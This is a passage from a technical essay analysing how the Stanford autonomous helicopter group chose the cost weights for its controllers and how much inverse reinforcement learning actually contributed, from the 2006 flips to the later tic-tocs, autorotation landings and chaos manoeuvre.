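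*Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (2026) deliberately uses this. Its learner has different dynamics from the expert, and its algorithm searches for a cost that makes the learner's controlled motion match the expert's. The cost includes products of states and inputs, and the method allows any positive definite R. Weights found this way are settings for the learner's controller and are weak evidence of what the expert wanted.

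The weights are even harder to determine if the observer has no dynamics model and records only the path. *Inferring System and Optimal Control Parameters of Closed-Loop Systems from Partial Observations* (Geadah, Arbelaiz and colleagues, 2025) shows that long-run data then determine only A − BK, the combined motion of system and controller, so a sluggish aircraft with a vigorous pilot can look the same as a responsive aircraft with a gentle one. The Stanford group also had recordings of the control inputs, which reduce the ambiguity.

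In the third row, the pilot reacts in simple proportion to a position that he sees one step late. His best gain is then about 0.385, because a higher one would make the helicopter oscillate. The observer pairs each input with the current position, which makes the gain look even lower, and concludes that the pilot weights effort nine times as heavily as error. The pilot's low gain was a sensible response to his reaction time, but the observer attributes it to a dislike of moving the stick.

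In the last row, the pilot flies optimally around a point unknown to the observer, who mistakes his steady distance from the assumed target for tolerance of error. A pilot performing a flip has his own idea of the manoeuvre, and nobody can expect it to match an engineer's list of positions at every tenth of a second. For a hover, the observer could detect the mistake by fitting a constant offset as well as a gain. A flip has a different target state at each step, so the number of unknown offsets grows with the length of the flight. *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Tracking with Unknown Target States* (2024) treats the target as one of the unknowns, which makes its method closer to the helicopter problem than one that takes the target as given.

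### Allowing for an imperfect pilot

Real pilots are also inconsistent, and no set of weights makes every stick movement optimal. *Maximum-entropy* methods, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, deal with this by treating good behaviour as likely instead of certain. They make the probability of a sequence of inputs proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so a departure from the best flight is less likely the more reward it loses.

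Computing these probabilities exactly means adding up over every possible flight, which is impractical for an aircraft with 12 states. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, avoided the sum by looking only at the neighbourhood of the demonstrated flight. They approximated the total reward there by a quadratic function of the inputs, with slope g and curvature matrix H. The log-likelihood of the demonstration becomes

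½ g'H⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| + constant

where |−H| is the determinant of −H. Near a peak in the reward, the first term is negative unless the slope is zero, so the method prefers weights that put the demonstration close to a peak. The second term favours a steep peak, meaning that nearby alternatives would have been clearly worse. The method adjusts the weights to make the sum as large as possible.

This has two advantages over the 2004 algorithm for a problem like the helicopter's. It doesn't need to compute a new optimal controller for every trial set of weights. It also requires only that no small change would improve the demonstration. Levine and Koltun's example is a driver who takes every turn perfectly on a route that is longer than necessary. They tested the method on simulated robot arms, navigation and driving, using human demonstrations for the driving.

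The method still can't determine the ratios between the weights from a flawless flight. When every error is zero, the slope is zero for any weights, and the likelihood rises as the weights grow. The overall scale of the weights represents the pilot's consistency in this framework, so the method treats a perfect flight as the work of an infinitely consistent pilot.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the squared error in maximum-entropy estimates of the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. A hundred times as many demonstrations therefore cut the typical error to a tenth. The result holds even if no weights explain the expert exactly; the estimate then approaches the best-fitting weights.

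However, the theorem measures error by how much each change in the weights affects the fit. A change that doesn't alter the expected behaviour counts as no error, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the ambiguities above will be resolved. It also assumes bounded features, and squared position error is unbounded unless someone imposes a limit.

Yu and colleagues tested their method on a chain of six masses joined by springs, which has 12 states and 4 inputs, like the helicopter. They estimated the dynamics as well as full Q and R matrices. With noise at about 3% of the signal's size, the median squared error, summed over all entries of Q and R, fell from 0.110 with 30 demonstrations to 0.024 with 1,000. In unsquared terms, 33 times as much data roughly halved the error. The conditions were favourable, partly because the rule for the final weight was known. The dynamics were also linear,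 the demonstrations exactly optimal and the target known, and none of these is certain when a human pilot flies flips.

The pilot's behaviour is easier to recover than his weights. Zhang and Ringh's estimate of the gain approaches the true gain as data accumulate, even though Q stays ambiguous. *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Problem with Poisson Jumps* (2026) reports a simulation in which the learned weights differed from the expert's but the gain matched to within 0.015.

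Jin and colleagues tested whether inferred weights are useful when conditions change. They recorded a controller with two states and one input at eight moments and used its two gains to infer three unknown entries of the cost matrix Q. The inferred matrix was wrong, as expected, because two gains are too few to determine three entries. They then shortened the planning horizon from ten steps to four and compared predictions for 1,000 new states. Recomputing the controller from the inferred cost gave an average error of 0.16, while reusing the directly fitted gain gave 0.70. With 5% noise in the recorded inputs, the errors were 0.14 and 0.68.

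A helicopter controller can therefore work well with weights that differ from the pilot's. Ambiguity alone can't explain why the weights inferred in 2006 were often unsafe, because equivalent weights produce the same controller, at least in the model used to infer them. Weights fitted to a target the pilot wasn't following would not be equivalent to the pilot's, so a mistaken target is another possible cause, along with the model errors and extreme intermediate weights already mentioned.

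## How were the weights set for the 2006 flips, rolls and funnels?

Abbeel and colleagues' 2006 paper covers the choice of weights in one paragraph and a few sentences about individual manoeuvres. The cost had 24 features of four kinds: squared errors, squared inputs, squared changes in the inputs between time steps, and squared running totals of past error. The group considered the trade-off between these features critical for flying well, but the paper does not list all 24 or give their weights. Abbeel's doctoral dissertation, *Apprenticeship Learning and Reinforcement Learning with Application to Robotic Control* (2008), is the natural place to look for these details.

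The recorded pilot was presumably Ben Tse, whom the authors thank for flying the helicopter. Stanford's project page lists him as its pilot from November 2003 to November 2006, the month the flip, roll and funnel videos are dated. The weights that Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm produced from the recording were "often unsafe to fly on the helicopter", so the group stopped following the algorithm strictly and chose weights by hand.

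Abbeel and colleagues write that the weights were "often" unsafe, which implies that some were safe, but they don't say how many. They mention no crash, so they may have rejected the weights in simulation or just by looking at them. They don't say which manoeuvre the pilot was flying in the recording. They also say the unsafe weights came from "throughout the iterations", but not whether the final weights were unsafe too.

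If only the intermediate weights had been dangerous, the group could have run the whole algorithm in the simulator and flown just the last controller. They tuned the weights by hand instead, which suggests that the last controller was no more trustworthy than the others, or that the simulator was too inaccurate to show whether it was.

### Tuning by hand, with the pilot as a guide

In the replacement procedure, the group compared the controller's flight with the pilot's and raised or lowered the weights on the features that differed most. Then they computed a new controller and compared again. Abbeel and colleagues described this as following "the philosophy, but not the strict formulation" of the inverse reinforcement learning algorithm.

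The one-variable example shows why this can be safer. The pilot again flies with a gain of 0.5, as if squared effort mattered twice as much as squared error, and the designer starts with equal weights. The first controller has 12% less squared error than the pilot and 34% more squared input. The input differs more, so the designer raises the effort weight by half. The new controller still uses 13% more squared input than the pilot, so the designer raises the weight again.

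| Controller | Error weight q | Effort weight r | Gain K | Mean squared error | Mean squared input | Extra cost by the pilot's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 1 | 1 | 0.618 | 1.17 | 0.447 | 3.3% |
| After one change | 1 | 1.5 | 0.549 | 1.26 | 0.378 | 0.6% |
| After two changes | 1 | 2 | 0.500 | 1.33 | 0.333 | 0% |

Every controller in the table would be fine to fly. The 2004 algorithm, starting from the same first guess and allowed only to penalise, immediately produced a controller that did nothing. In each round it discards the current weights and builds new ones from the differences between the pilot and the controllers tried so far. The hand procedure keeps the current weights and uses the differences only to decide which way to move them, so a nearly correct controller stays nearly correct. Tripling the effort weight in one step would overshoot to a gain of 0.434,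 but would increase the cost by only 1.3%.

Some later algorithms work in much the same way. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning can repeatedly update the reward weights by adding a small multiple of the pilot's feature totals minus the totals expected under the current weights. This is the direction in which the likelihood of the pilot's flight increases fastest. If the weights are costs instead of rewards, the update raises the weight on any feature whose total is higher for the controller than for the pilot, and lowers it if the controller's total is lower. The Stanford procedure would have been a reasonable inverse reinforcement learning algorithm if it had used measured totals and a fixed step size.

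As far as the paper shows, though, people decided which differences stood out, how far to move each weight and when to stop. They could also use knowledge that was not in the recording, such as the fact that position error is never desirable in itself.

They must have relied heavily on such knowledge, because 24 weights are too many for blind trial and error. Fixing the overall scale leaves 23 ratios to choose, and trying only three values of each would mean testing about 94 billion combinations. Tuning by hand works only if the engineer has a fair idea of which weight causes which fault, or if very many combinations are good enough.

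The second condition probably held less well in 2006 than later. In 2010 Abbeel and colleagues wrote that a fairly wide range of reward functions worked well, likely because the helicopter could by then very nearly fly the target trajectories. It often could not fly hand-specified targets that closely, and all the targets in 2006 were hand-specified.

### The flip

Abbeel and colleagues describe the tuning step by step only for the flip. They chose the entries of Q and R by hand, and took about an hour to get a controller that could flip indefinitely in their simulator.

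Flipping continuously is a harder test than a single flip, because the controller has to correct its errors during the flips and can't pause to hover between them. But a controller could pass this test with a style quite unlike the pilot's, and the group mentions no comparison with him at this stage.

The pilot had still helped to build the simulator. The dynamics model for the flips and rolls came from five minutes of data in which he moved each of the four controls back and forth at varying frequencies. He kept the helicopter upright because the sensors were much less accurate when it was upside down. This inaccuracy would also have affected any attempt to infer weights from a recorded flip, since the helicopter is upside down for half of a flip.

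The real helicopter oscillated under the first controller but not during the pilot's flips, so the group raised the penalty on changes in the inputs, which produced the final controller. Abbeel and colleagues describe this step as following the inverse reinforcement learning procedure.

The rule does have the right form for correcting oscillation. An oscillating controller keeps moving the controls back and forth, so its total of squared input changes is large. If the pilot's total is smaller, the rule raises the weight on that feature.

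The comparison only works, however, if the controller's totals come from real flight. In the earlier delay example, with an error weight of 10 and an effort weight of 1, the mean squared change in the input is 1.5 in a simulator that omits the delay and 6.9 on an aircraft that has it. An algorithm that used the simulator's total would be working with less than a quarter of the real value.

The Stanford simulator was better than this because it included the sensor noise and the filter that delayed the measurements. The flip controller worked in simulation but oscillated outdoors, so the cause was probably something else that the model left out. The higher weight compensated for it, so the weight is poor evidence of how much the pilot disliked moving the sticks, even though his flying prompted the change.

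An engineer who sees a helicopter oscillate will try to stop it with or without a recording of an expert. The pilot's flights added proof that this helicopter could flip smoothly, so the oscillation was a fault in the controller and not an unavoidable part of the manoeuvre. That proof showed only which way to move one of the 24 weights, not how far.

The group may well have made this comparison by eye, because the exact feature is hard to define for a human pilot. A flip needs some fast changes in the inputs, and a penalty on all changes would discourage them. Abbeel and colleagues therefore designed the controller in two phases:

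1. DDP found the sequence of inputs that would be optimal if there were no noise.
2. DDP then computed the flight controller, with each input redefined as the departure from that planned sequence.

In the second phase, the penalty applies only to unplanned changes. A recording of the pilot contains his stick movements but not his plan, so nobody can tell which movements were corrections. Subtracting the computer's plan from his inputs wouldn't solve this, because it would count every difference between his technique and the computer's as a correction. The 2004 algorithm requires the pilot's total for each feature, and here that total depends on a guess about what he intended. A person comparing two flights doesn't need the total, because they can see which one wobbles.

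### The roll

Abbeel and colleagues reused the flip's cost matrices for the roll, in which the helicopter turns about its nose-to-tail axis instead of its side-to-side axis. They report no further changes to the weights.

A reward function should carry over to related tasks, so it counts in favour of the flip's weights that they also worked for the roll, though the two manoeuvres are similar. Both turn the helicopter through 360 degrees while it is meant to stay in one place, and both use negative collective halfway round to regain height. Because the weights were reused, the pilot's rolls had no reported influence on the weights that flew the roll.

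In 2010 Abbeel and colleagues called the early flips and rolls reliable but "novice-level", well below what their expert pilot could do. The weights may not have been at fault, because the target trajectories were also hand-made and the helicopter could not fly them.

### The funnels

A funnel's target is much easier to write down. In the tail-in version, the helicopter flew sideways around a circle with a radius of 5 metres at 5.3 metres per second, so one circuit took about six seconds. The rotor had to hold the helicopter up and also push it towards the centre of the circle. If r is the radius, v the speed and g the acceleration due to gravity, the push towards the centre has to supply an acceleration of v²/r, which requires a pitch angle of

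θ = arctan(v² / (rg))

For these numbers the angle is 30 degrees. The designer can therefore calculate the position, speed and approximate attitude at every moment with a few lines of geometry, which nobody could do for a flip.

Over twelve circuits, the root-mean-square error was 1.5 metres in position and 15 degrees in heading. (A root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error, so it counts large errors more heavily than a plain average.) Abbeel and colleagues judged that expert pilots could keep up this accuracy for one or two circuits at most, though 1.5 metres is not a small error on a 5-metre circle. They gave no error figures for the nose-in funnel and wrote only that its path was highly repeatable and would be difficult for a person to match.

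The paper has very little on how the group set the funnels' weights. It includes no tuning time for them, no example of a weight that the group raised or lowered after watching the pilot, and no indication of whether the group started from the flip's matrices. The general description of hand tuning presumably applies to the funnels, since it concerns the whole reward function.

The reported details are mostly about other parts of the controller. The plain penalty on input changes was enough for the funnels, without the two-phase design, but they also depended on a term for accumulated heading error. The first funnel controllers performed worse than the first flip and roll controllers, and Abbeel and colleagues describe fixing this by improving the dynamics model. They had already included the pilot's funnels in the model's data. They then twice flew the controller, added the new flight data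 and refitted the model. It is unknown whether they changed the weights between rounds.

The funnels also show a problem with matching the pilot. If a controller already holds the circle more accurately than the pilot does, a strict comparison of features would lower the weight on position error, because the pilot has more of it. In the one-variable example, the same comparison led the 2004 algorithm to reward position error. It seems unlikely that anyone at Stanford wanted a less accurate funnel. Abbeel and colleagues defined a good funnel as a repeatable one, in which the helicopter passes through the same points on every circuit. This standard comes from the sport, and they could apply it without measuring a pilot's flight.

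The controller could have flown better than the pilot even if its weights matched his priorities, because a computer can correct the helicopter ten times a second without fatigue. To tell whether different priorities or better execution explains the result, one would need the weights and the feature totals for both the pilot and the controller, and the paper includes none of these.

### What "converged" could mean

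After describing the hand tuning, Abbeel and colleagues added that "the algorithm still converged in a small number of iterations". For the 2004 algorithm, convergence would mean that the margin had fallen to the chosen tolerance, which Abbeel and Ng proved must happen.

Their proof doesn't cover hand tuning, because it depends on how the algorithm picks its weights in each round. People who pick weights by judgment might do better than the algorithm, or they might keep changing the weights without improving them.

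The group gives no tolerance, final difference or count of the rounds, so "converged" probably means that they ran out of differences worth fixing. They could still have used a numerical stopping rule, adding up the 24 features for both flights after each change and stopping once the totals were close. For the flip, they describe only one revision after the first real flight. The number of iterations was indeed small if it counts only flight tests, but it may not have been if it includes the hour of tuning in the simulator, when the group presumably tried many settings.

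The paper also describes another iterative procedure, and the two are easy to mix up. In this one, Abbeel and colleagues repeatedly fly a controller, add the data and refit the dynamics model, which they also call apprenticeship learning. They report that it never took more than three iterations, and they cite a proof that the number of iterations needed to reach expert performance grows only polynomially. The funnels' two rounds were part of this procedure. The guarantee applies to the model and doesn't cover weights chosen by hand.

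### How much credit the demonstration deserves

In the abstract, Abbeel and colleagues wrote that the pilot flew the helicopter "to help us find" a dynamics model and a reward function, which is a fair summary of what they did. In the conclusion, they wrote that they used apprenticeship learning algorithms "to determine the reward function". That is harder to reconcile with their account of the flip, in which an algorithm produced weights from the pilot's flight but the group flew with weights that people had picked. *Apprenticeship Learning for Helicopter Control*, published three years later, used similarly strong wording.

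The conclusion's wording is inaccurate even if the target trajectory counts as part of the reward, because in 2006 people specified both the targets and the weights.

The authors said plainly in the main text how they had chosen the weights, but someone who read only the abstract and the conclusion could easily believe that the helicopter flew with inferred weights.

There is still a decent case for the authors' description. They compared the controller with the pilot, and in the flip this comparison led to a change that fixed a specific fault. The 2004 algorithm was guaranteed only to match the pilot's performance, not to find his true weights. If each change by hand brought the helicopter closer to his flying, the procedure served the same purpose, and hand-picked weights might do this just as well as weights from an optimiser.

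The paper doesn't report the distance between the pilot's features and the controller's before or after the tuning, so we can't tell how much closer the tuning brought them. It also doesn't include a comparison with engineers tuning the same controller for the same length of time without seeing the pilot fly. For the flip, such engineers would probably have chosen similar weights, since they too would have seen the oscillation and had an obvious weight to raise. It's harder to guess how they would have done on the funnels, because the only correction the group describes was to the dynamics model.

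## How were the weights set for the later airshows, engine-off landings and chaos manoeuvre?

The group's papers from 2007 onwards contain less about the weights than the 2006 paper, although the flying is far more ambitious. Stanford University's project page dates the first tic-toc videos to September 2007, the first airshow and the first chaos manoeuvre to November 2007, and the engine-off landing to May 2008. In a tic-toc, the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings rapidly back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. Garett Oku took over from Ben Tse as pilot in November 2006, so if the group carried over any weights from the earlier work, it had chosen them with a different pilot's flying in mind.

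The group now took the target trajectory from the pilot. In 2006 people wrote the targets by hand, but this didn't work for the tic-toc because pitch, thrust, and horizontal and vertical motion all depend on one another. *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* (Coates, Abbeel and Ng, 2008) reports that the group's hand-written tic-toc targets failed repeatedly, whereas the helicopter flew the target inferred from demonstrations on the first attempt. The group therefore can't have tuned the weights on failed flights of the new target, although it may have tuned them in simulation or on other manoeuvres.

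### Inferring the target instead of the weights

The inference relies on the pilot making different mistakes each time. The algorithm treats each demonstration as a noisy copy of one unobserved intended flight, stretched or squeezed in time. It also lets each copy drift slowly in position and requires the intended flight to roughly obey the dynamics model. It alternates between estimating the intended flight from the demonstrations and realigning the demonstrations in time to fit that estimate. The pilot can add advice, for example that a good flip stays in one place. For each manoeuvre or airshow, Abbeel and colleagues collected about ten demonstrations and typically used the best five or so.

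The inferred flight includes the control inputs as well as the helicopter's motion. This removes one obstacle from 2006, when nobody could tell which of the pilot's stick movements were corrections. With five demonstrations, the movements common to all five were probably planned, and most of the rest were corrections or mistakes. The trajectory algorithm treats the corrections as noise, but an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm could have used them, together with the errors that prompted them, to estimate the pilot's weights.

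The algorithm estimates variances, which describe how widely the recordings scatter around the intended flight. These variances determine how closely the inferred target follows the recordings. They are easy to mistake for cost weights, which instead determine how strongly the controller corrects an error.

An engineer could turn the variances into cost weights by giving the most weight to errors in whatever the pilot keeps most constant. If his height scattered by half a metre and his sideways position by two metres, squared height error would get 16 times the weight of squared sideways error. This rule would work poorly for a flip. Coates and colleagues point out that even an expert finds it hard to keep a helicopter centred on one point during aerobatics. The recorded positions therefore scatter widely, and the rule would give position too little weight, even though the pilot's advice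 is to stay in place.

### The papers of 2007 and 2008

The group first described the new approach in a two-page workshop abstract from 2007, *Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Demonstrations*. In it, Coates, Abbeel and Ng contrast the approach with inverse reinforcement learning, in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features "rather than being defined by a trajectory". But a target trajectory does not determine the weights, and the abstract contains no account of how the group chose them for its own flights.

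The 2008 conference paper has one sentence on the cost. It penalises departures from the target states, from the target inputs and from the target changes in input between time steps. With stars for target values, Δu for the change in input and a third weight matrix S, one way to write this is

(s − s\*)'Q(s − s\*) + (u − u\*)'R(u − u\*) + (Δu − Δu\*)'S(Δu − Δu\*)

Coates and colleagues give no values for the weights and no method for choosing them.

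The cost penalizes only departures from a plan, as in the second phase of the 2006 flip controller, so the group could raise the weight on input changes to suppress oscillation with less risk of spoiling the flip. In 2008, however, the plan came from the pilot's demonstrations instead of DDP.

### Choosing a reward function in 2010

In their 2010 journal article, Abbeel and colleagues set out the whole method in numbered steps. Step 3(a), which follows the steps for the dynamics model and the target, is to "choose a reward function" that penalises deviation from the inferred target, but they give no procedure for making this choice.

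If the helicopter flies badly, the engineers add the new flight data to the dynamics model and return to step 3(b), which recomputes the controller with the same reward function. In 2006, the group had instead responded to the oscillating flip by raising a weight.

At step 3(a), Abbeel and colleagues make their remark about the "fairly wide range" of reward functions that worked with a nearly flyable target. The one-variable example shows how much difference such a target can make. Suppose the target alternates at every step between one metre left and one metre right of a point, while gusts push the aircraft off by about 10 centimetres a step. In one version, the target includes the inputs that produce these jumps, and the cost penalises only departures from those inputs. In the other, the designer specifies only the positions, and the cost penalises the whole input. The table gives the root-mean-square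 error over a long flight, with an error weight of 1.

| Effort weight r | Error when the target includes matching inputs | Error when the target has positions only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 cm | 30 cm |
| 1 | 11 cm | 81 cm |
| 10 | 15 cm | 99 cm |

When the target includes matching inputs, a hundredfold change in the effort weight adds 5 centimetres of error. When it includes only positions, the same change determines whether the aircraft swings 71 centimetres to each side or barely 2. A hand-made flip target is worse still, because no inputs could make the helicopter follow it.

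The remark about the wide range is informal. Abbeel and colleagues don't list the reward functions they tried or say whether they tried them in flight or only in simulation. One of their footnotes also shows that the range had limits. They added running totals of past position error to the cost, with older errors fading by 1% per time step. These totals brought no benefit, and increasing their weight often produced unstable controllers. The group suggests this may be because the helicopter can push directly only along its thrust axis, whose direction keeps changing.

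It would also be easy to set such a weight too high. A steady error of one metre builds up to a running total of 99 metres, so at equal weights the squared total adds nearly 10,000 times as much to the cost as the squared error.

Strong wind probably narrows the range as well. Abbeel and colleagues describe a tic-toc in which the wind pushed the helicopter so far away that it had to turn inwards by 90 degrees to get back. They credit the recovery to recomputing the controller in flight, but the weights also strongly influence the route back from an error that large.

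Abbeel and colleagues say that they could teach the helicopter a new manoeuvre in less than an hour, which is indirect evidence that the weights needed little attention. In 2006, just finding flip weights that worked in the simulator took about an hour, so by 2010 the group must either have found suitable weights quickly or already had them from earlier manoeuvres. The article's formulas give Q and R a time index, which would let the weights change between a loop and a flip, but the group doesn't say whether it changed them during an airshow or used a single set throughout.

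The article does compare hand-tuned and learned values for another part of the system, the filter that estimates the helicopter's motion from its sensors. Hand-tuned noise variances gave reasonable estimates, but variances learned from data did significantly better, especially when the helicopter was rotating fast. The article contains no such comparison for the cost weights.

### Two meanings of "reward function"

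The 2010 article has a section called "Learning a Reward Function from Multiple Demonstrations", but the algorithm in that section learns the target trajectory. The word "reward" doesn't appear again until the discussion of LQR two sections later. There it refers to the weights, since the matrices Q and R "parameterize the reward function". Abbeel and colleagues don't use the term in their list of contributions, where they describe learning a "trajectory-based task specification".

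In their related-work passages, the 2008 paper finds "strong similarities" with inverse reinforcement learning and the 2010 article finds "strong connections", but both use the narrower meaning of "reward function", which excludes trajectories. By that definition, the method described in the section on learning a reward function does not learn a reward function.

The heading is still defensible. Changing the target changes which flights score well, so inferring a target means inferring part of the reward. But readers who know inverse reinforcement learning as a way to find feature weights will expect the section to explain how the group found its weights.

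*Apprenticeship Learning for Helicopter Control*, from 2009, promises reward parameters as well as target trajectories. The outline that follows lists sections on the dynamics model and trajectory learning but doesn't mention reward parameters. They would most naturally belong in the section on the control algorithm.

### The engine-off landing

If a helicopter's engine fails, the pilot can let it sink so that the air flowing through the rotor keeps the blades turning. Just above the ground, he uses the energy stored in the rotor to slow the descent. Pilots call this autorotation. (In the tests, the group reduced the engine to idle, which disengaged it from the rotor.) The group first reported its landings in 2008, and Abbeel and colleagues describe the targets and the penalised errors in the 2010 article. The landing has three phases:

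1. In the *glide*, the target is constant: 8 metres per second forwards, 5 metres per second downwards, a level attitude and a rotor speed of 1,150 revolutions per minute. The group took typical values from the pilot's own glides.
2. In the *flare*, which starts 9 metres above the ground, the target is the pilot's best recorded flare, slowed down so that the helicopter has no horizontal speed at the end.
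3. In the *landing*, from half a metre up, the target is zero velocity and a level attitude while the rotor runs down.

The group therefore chose these targets by hand from the pilot's recordings, without the algorithm that combines several demonstrations.

The cost penalises errors in velocity, rate of rotation, altitude, orientation and rotor speed. It omits horizontal position, in effect giving it a weight of zero, so the controller does not steer towards a particular landing spot.

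The 2006 cost did not include rotor speed, because a governor on the engine holds it steady in powered flight. Engine-off landings therefore needed a new weight to set how much an error in rotor speed mattered relative to other errors, such as descending too fast. Abbeel and colleagues neither give this weight nor explain how they chose it. It was at least good enough, because all 25 test landings were gentle and caused no damage.

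The pilot's trade-offs would have been a doubtful guide here, because he judges height more accurately than the computer does, while the computer measures rotor speed more accurately. He prefers to come in fast and pitch back at just the right moment, converting forward speed into rotor speed. Abbeel and colleagues considered a slower flare safer for the computer, which can hold the rotor speed more accurately on the way down and so needs less forward speed in reserve. Weights fitted to the pilot's flares might imply that he didn't mind speed near the ground, when in fact he was relying on his better judgement of height.

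### Chaos

In the chaos manoeuvre, the helicopter flips repeatedly in place while spinning about its vertical axis, typically at more than 300 degrees per second. Abbeel and colleagues taught the controller this manoeuvre from demonstrations of ordinary in-place flips, so the target trajectory used no recording of a pilot flying a chaos.

The fast spin in a chaos was too nonlinear for the group's usual controller. At the 320 degrees per second they used, the helicopter turns 16 degrees between commands. They therefore removed the spin from the dynamics model, the target and the cost. The resulting controller steers the plane of the rotor whichever way the nose points. For an ordinary flip, this controller can let the tail drift. For a chaos, the group kept the flip's target for the rotor and set a constant spin rate separately.

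Heading error thus has no weight in this cost. The controller can command rotation about three axes, but rotation about the vertical axis has no effect in the simplified model. Without a weight on that input, every amount of it would be equally good. The cost penalises all inputs, so the best amount is zero for any positive weight, and the engineers could not have learned the weight's value from a pilot's preferences.

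The controller outputs a series of desired rotation rates, which a further controller for each axis then has to achieve. The group designed these per-axis controllers by LQR too, so the chaos manoeuvre needs a second layer of weights. The article doesn't give values for either layer.

Matching a human pilot's chaos more closely might not have helped, because pilots often fall into a rhythm that synchronises the spin with the flips. Abbeel and colleagues write that a proper chaos should look as if it never repeats.

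### A rule for raising the weights

Members of the group also wrote an encyclopedia entry on autonomous helicopter flight, which does include a procedure for learning the weights. According to the entry, the reward function encodes both the trajectory and the trade-offs between errors, and demonstrations can supply both. The entry describes inferring the trajectory from several demonstrations and learning the weights by inverse reinforcement learning, where the reward is again a weighted sum of features. The designer adds up each feature over a recorded demonstration and multiplies the total by the feature's weight. If the pilot does better than the controller on a feature, the designer increases that feature's weight.

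This is close to the hand tuning of 2006, except that in 2006 the group also lowered weights. Because only the ratios between weights matter, raising one has the same effect as lowering all the others. But the new rule does not change a weight when the controller is already better than the pilot on that feature. It would not have lowered the position weight just because the group's funnels were more accurate than the pilot's.

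Although the entry doesn't say so, the rule also implies that tuning can stop once the controller does at least as well as the pilot on every feature, because no weight then needs raising. At that point, the controller's total cost is no higher than the pilot's under any non-negative weights, including the pilot's own, whatever they are. If he flies optimally, the controller can reach this point only by matching him. If he wobbles and drifts, as real pilots do, controllers with many different weights may reach it, which fits the wide range that Abbeel and colleagues found.

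The rule is weaker as an inference about the pilot. According to the entry, his doing better than the controller on a feature suggests that he values it more. But he may instead sense it better, or the controller may be relying on a faulty dynamics model, as it probably was when the first flip oscillated in 2006. Raising the weight can improve the flight in any of these cases, but the entry doesn't specify how much to raise it.

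According to the entry, this method guided the choice of reward for many manoeuvres during flight testing. The entry cites the 2006 paper, the 2008 paper on engine-off landings and the 2008 conference paper. The 2006 paper supports the claim with the example of the flip. The 2008 conference paper doesn't mention such a comparison, and the steps in the 2010 article don't include one after a test flight.

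These accounts don't necessarily conflict. The group may have used the pilot as a guide to find weights that worked for the first few manoeuvres and then kept those weights, or may have made the comparison only when a flight looked wrong. In the entry's account, the comparison only guided the choice, so people could still have set the final numbers by hand.

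## How much of the flying performance came from the weights?

To measure how much the inferred weights contributed, the group could have flown the same helicopter with weights inferred from the pilot and then with weights set by hand, keeping the target trajectory and dynamics model the same. Abbeel and colleagues (2006, 2010) and Coates and colleagues (2008) report no such test in their papers. One could exist elsewhere, such as in Abbeel's August 2008 dissertation, which also came out of the project.

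The engine-off landings don't show how much the weights contributed either. *Autonomous Autorotation of an RC Helicopter* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2008) presented the first controller to land a model helicopter this way, so there was no earlier autonomous landing to compare it with. In separate tests of long glides, the controller usually held the rotor within 30 revolutions per minute of its target of 1,200, but many other weights might have done just as well.

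A fair test would also need a measure that doesn't depend on the weights, such as the distance from the target or the number of failed flights. The total cost of the flight is unsuitable because each controller has the lowest cost under its own weights. In the one-variable example, a controller designed for equal weights has an average cost per step of 1.62 under those weights, compared with 1.85 for a controller designed for an error weight ten times the effort weight. Under the unequal weights, the first controller's average cost is 12.2 and the second's is 10.9.

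The group's published comparisons mostly use position error, but the versions of the system they compare differ in several ways at once.

### The in-place rolls

Coates and colleagues compared their in-place rolls with those of 2006. The standard deviation of the helicopter's position in the plane perpendicular to the roll axis fell from about 4.6 metres to about 2.3. This measure suits two controllers with different targets because it reflects how far the helicopter wanders, regardless of the target. The flips also improved, but Coates and colleagues gave no figures for them.

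They named two changes. The pilot's demonstrations replaced the hand-written target, and a series of local dynamics models replaced the single model used for the whole manoeuvre. To build a local model for time t, the group refitted the coefficients and let a measurement from time t′ count in proportion to

exp(−(t − t′)²/σ²)

with σ usually between one and two seconds. If σ is one second, a measurement from one second away counts 37% as much as one from the moment itself, and a measurement from two seconds away counts 2%. (These data weights have nothing to do with the cost weights.) The method works because the air around the helicopter moves in much the same way each time it flies the same manoeuvre. The time within the manoeuvre can therefore stand in for airflow that nobody can measure.

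This was probably a large improvement, because the general model's predictions of vertical acceleration were off by as much as 3g (three times the acceleration due to gravity) during some manoeuvres. An uncorrected error of 1g puts the helicopter 4.9 metres from its predicted position after one second.

The two versions also differed in ways that the authors did not list as part of the comparison:

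- In 2006 the computer applied feedback gains that the group had computed before the flight. By 2008 it was re-planning in flight.
- In 2006 the group first used satellite receivers that measured velocity during flips and rolls, and later used ground cameras that measured position to within 25 centimetres. It is unclear which of these the helicopter used in the rolls that Coates and colleagues took as their baseline.
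- Garett Oku had replaced Ben Tse as pilot, and he also built the helicopter.
- The unpublished weights may have changed too.

Stanford University's project page lists intermediate versions that flew flips and rolls based on a single demonstration in June 2007, and flips based on several demonstrations that September. With error figures for both, we could tell how much of the performance came from using a pilot's flight at all and how much from combining several, but the 2008 and 2010 papers don't include them.

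One hint that the weights were not the main reason for the improvement is that the newer controller reduced error in the rolls while also using less collective overall, which means roughly that it used less energy. If the dynamics model is accurate, changing the weights lowers error but raises effort, or the reverse. To halve the standard deviation in the one-variable example by changing the weights alone, the designer would have to cut the effort weight from about 48 times the error weight to zero, and the mean squared input would rise fourteenfold.

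But this argument is incomplete. Position and collective are only two of the quantities in the cost, and others may have got worse. More importantly, new weights can reduce both error and effort when the model is wrong. In the earlier example with a late measurement, lowering the error weight from 10 to 1 cuts the mean squared error from 8.55 to 2.62 and the mean squared input from 7.2 to 1.0. The 2006 model was far from perfect, so better weights could have contributed to the smoother rolls.

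### The tic-toc, and flying without re-planning

The tic-toc failed repeatedly with a hand-written target, then succeeded on the first attempt with an inferred one. This is the most striking result in the 2008 paper, but also one of the hardest to interpret, because more than the target had changed. Coates and colleagues mention that the failed attempts used the 2006 control method, so the successful attempt also introduced local models and re-planning in flight.

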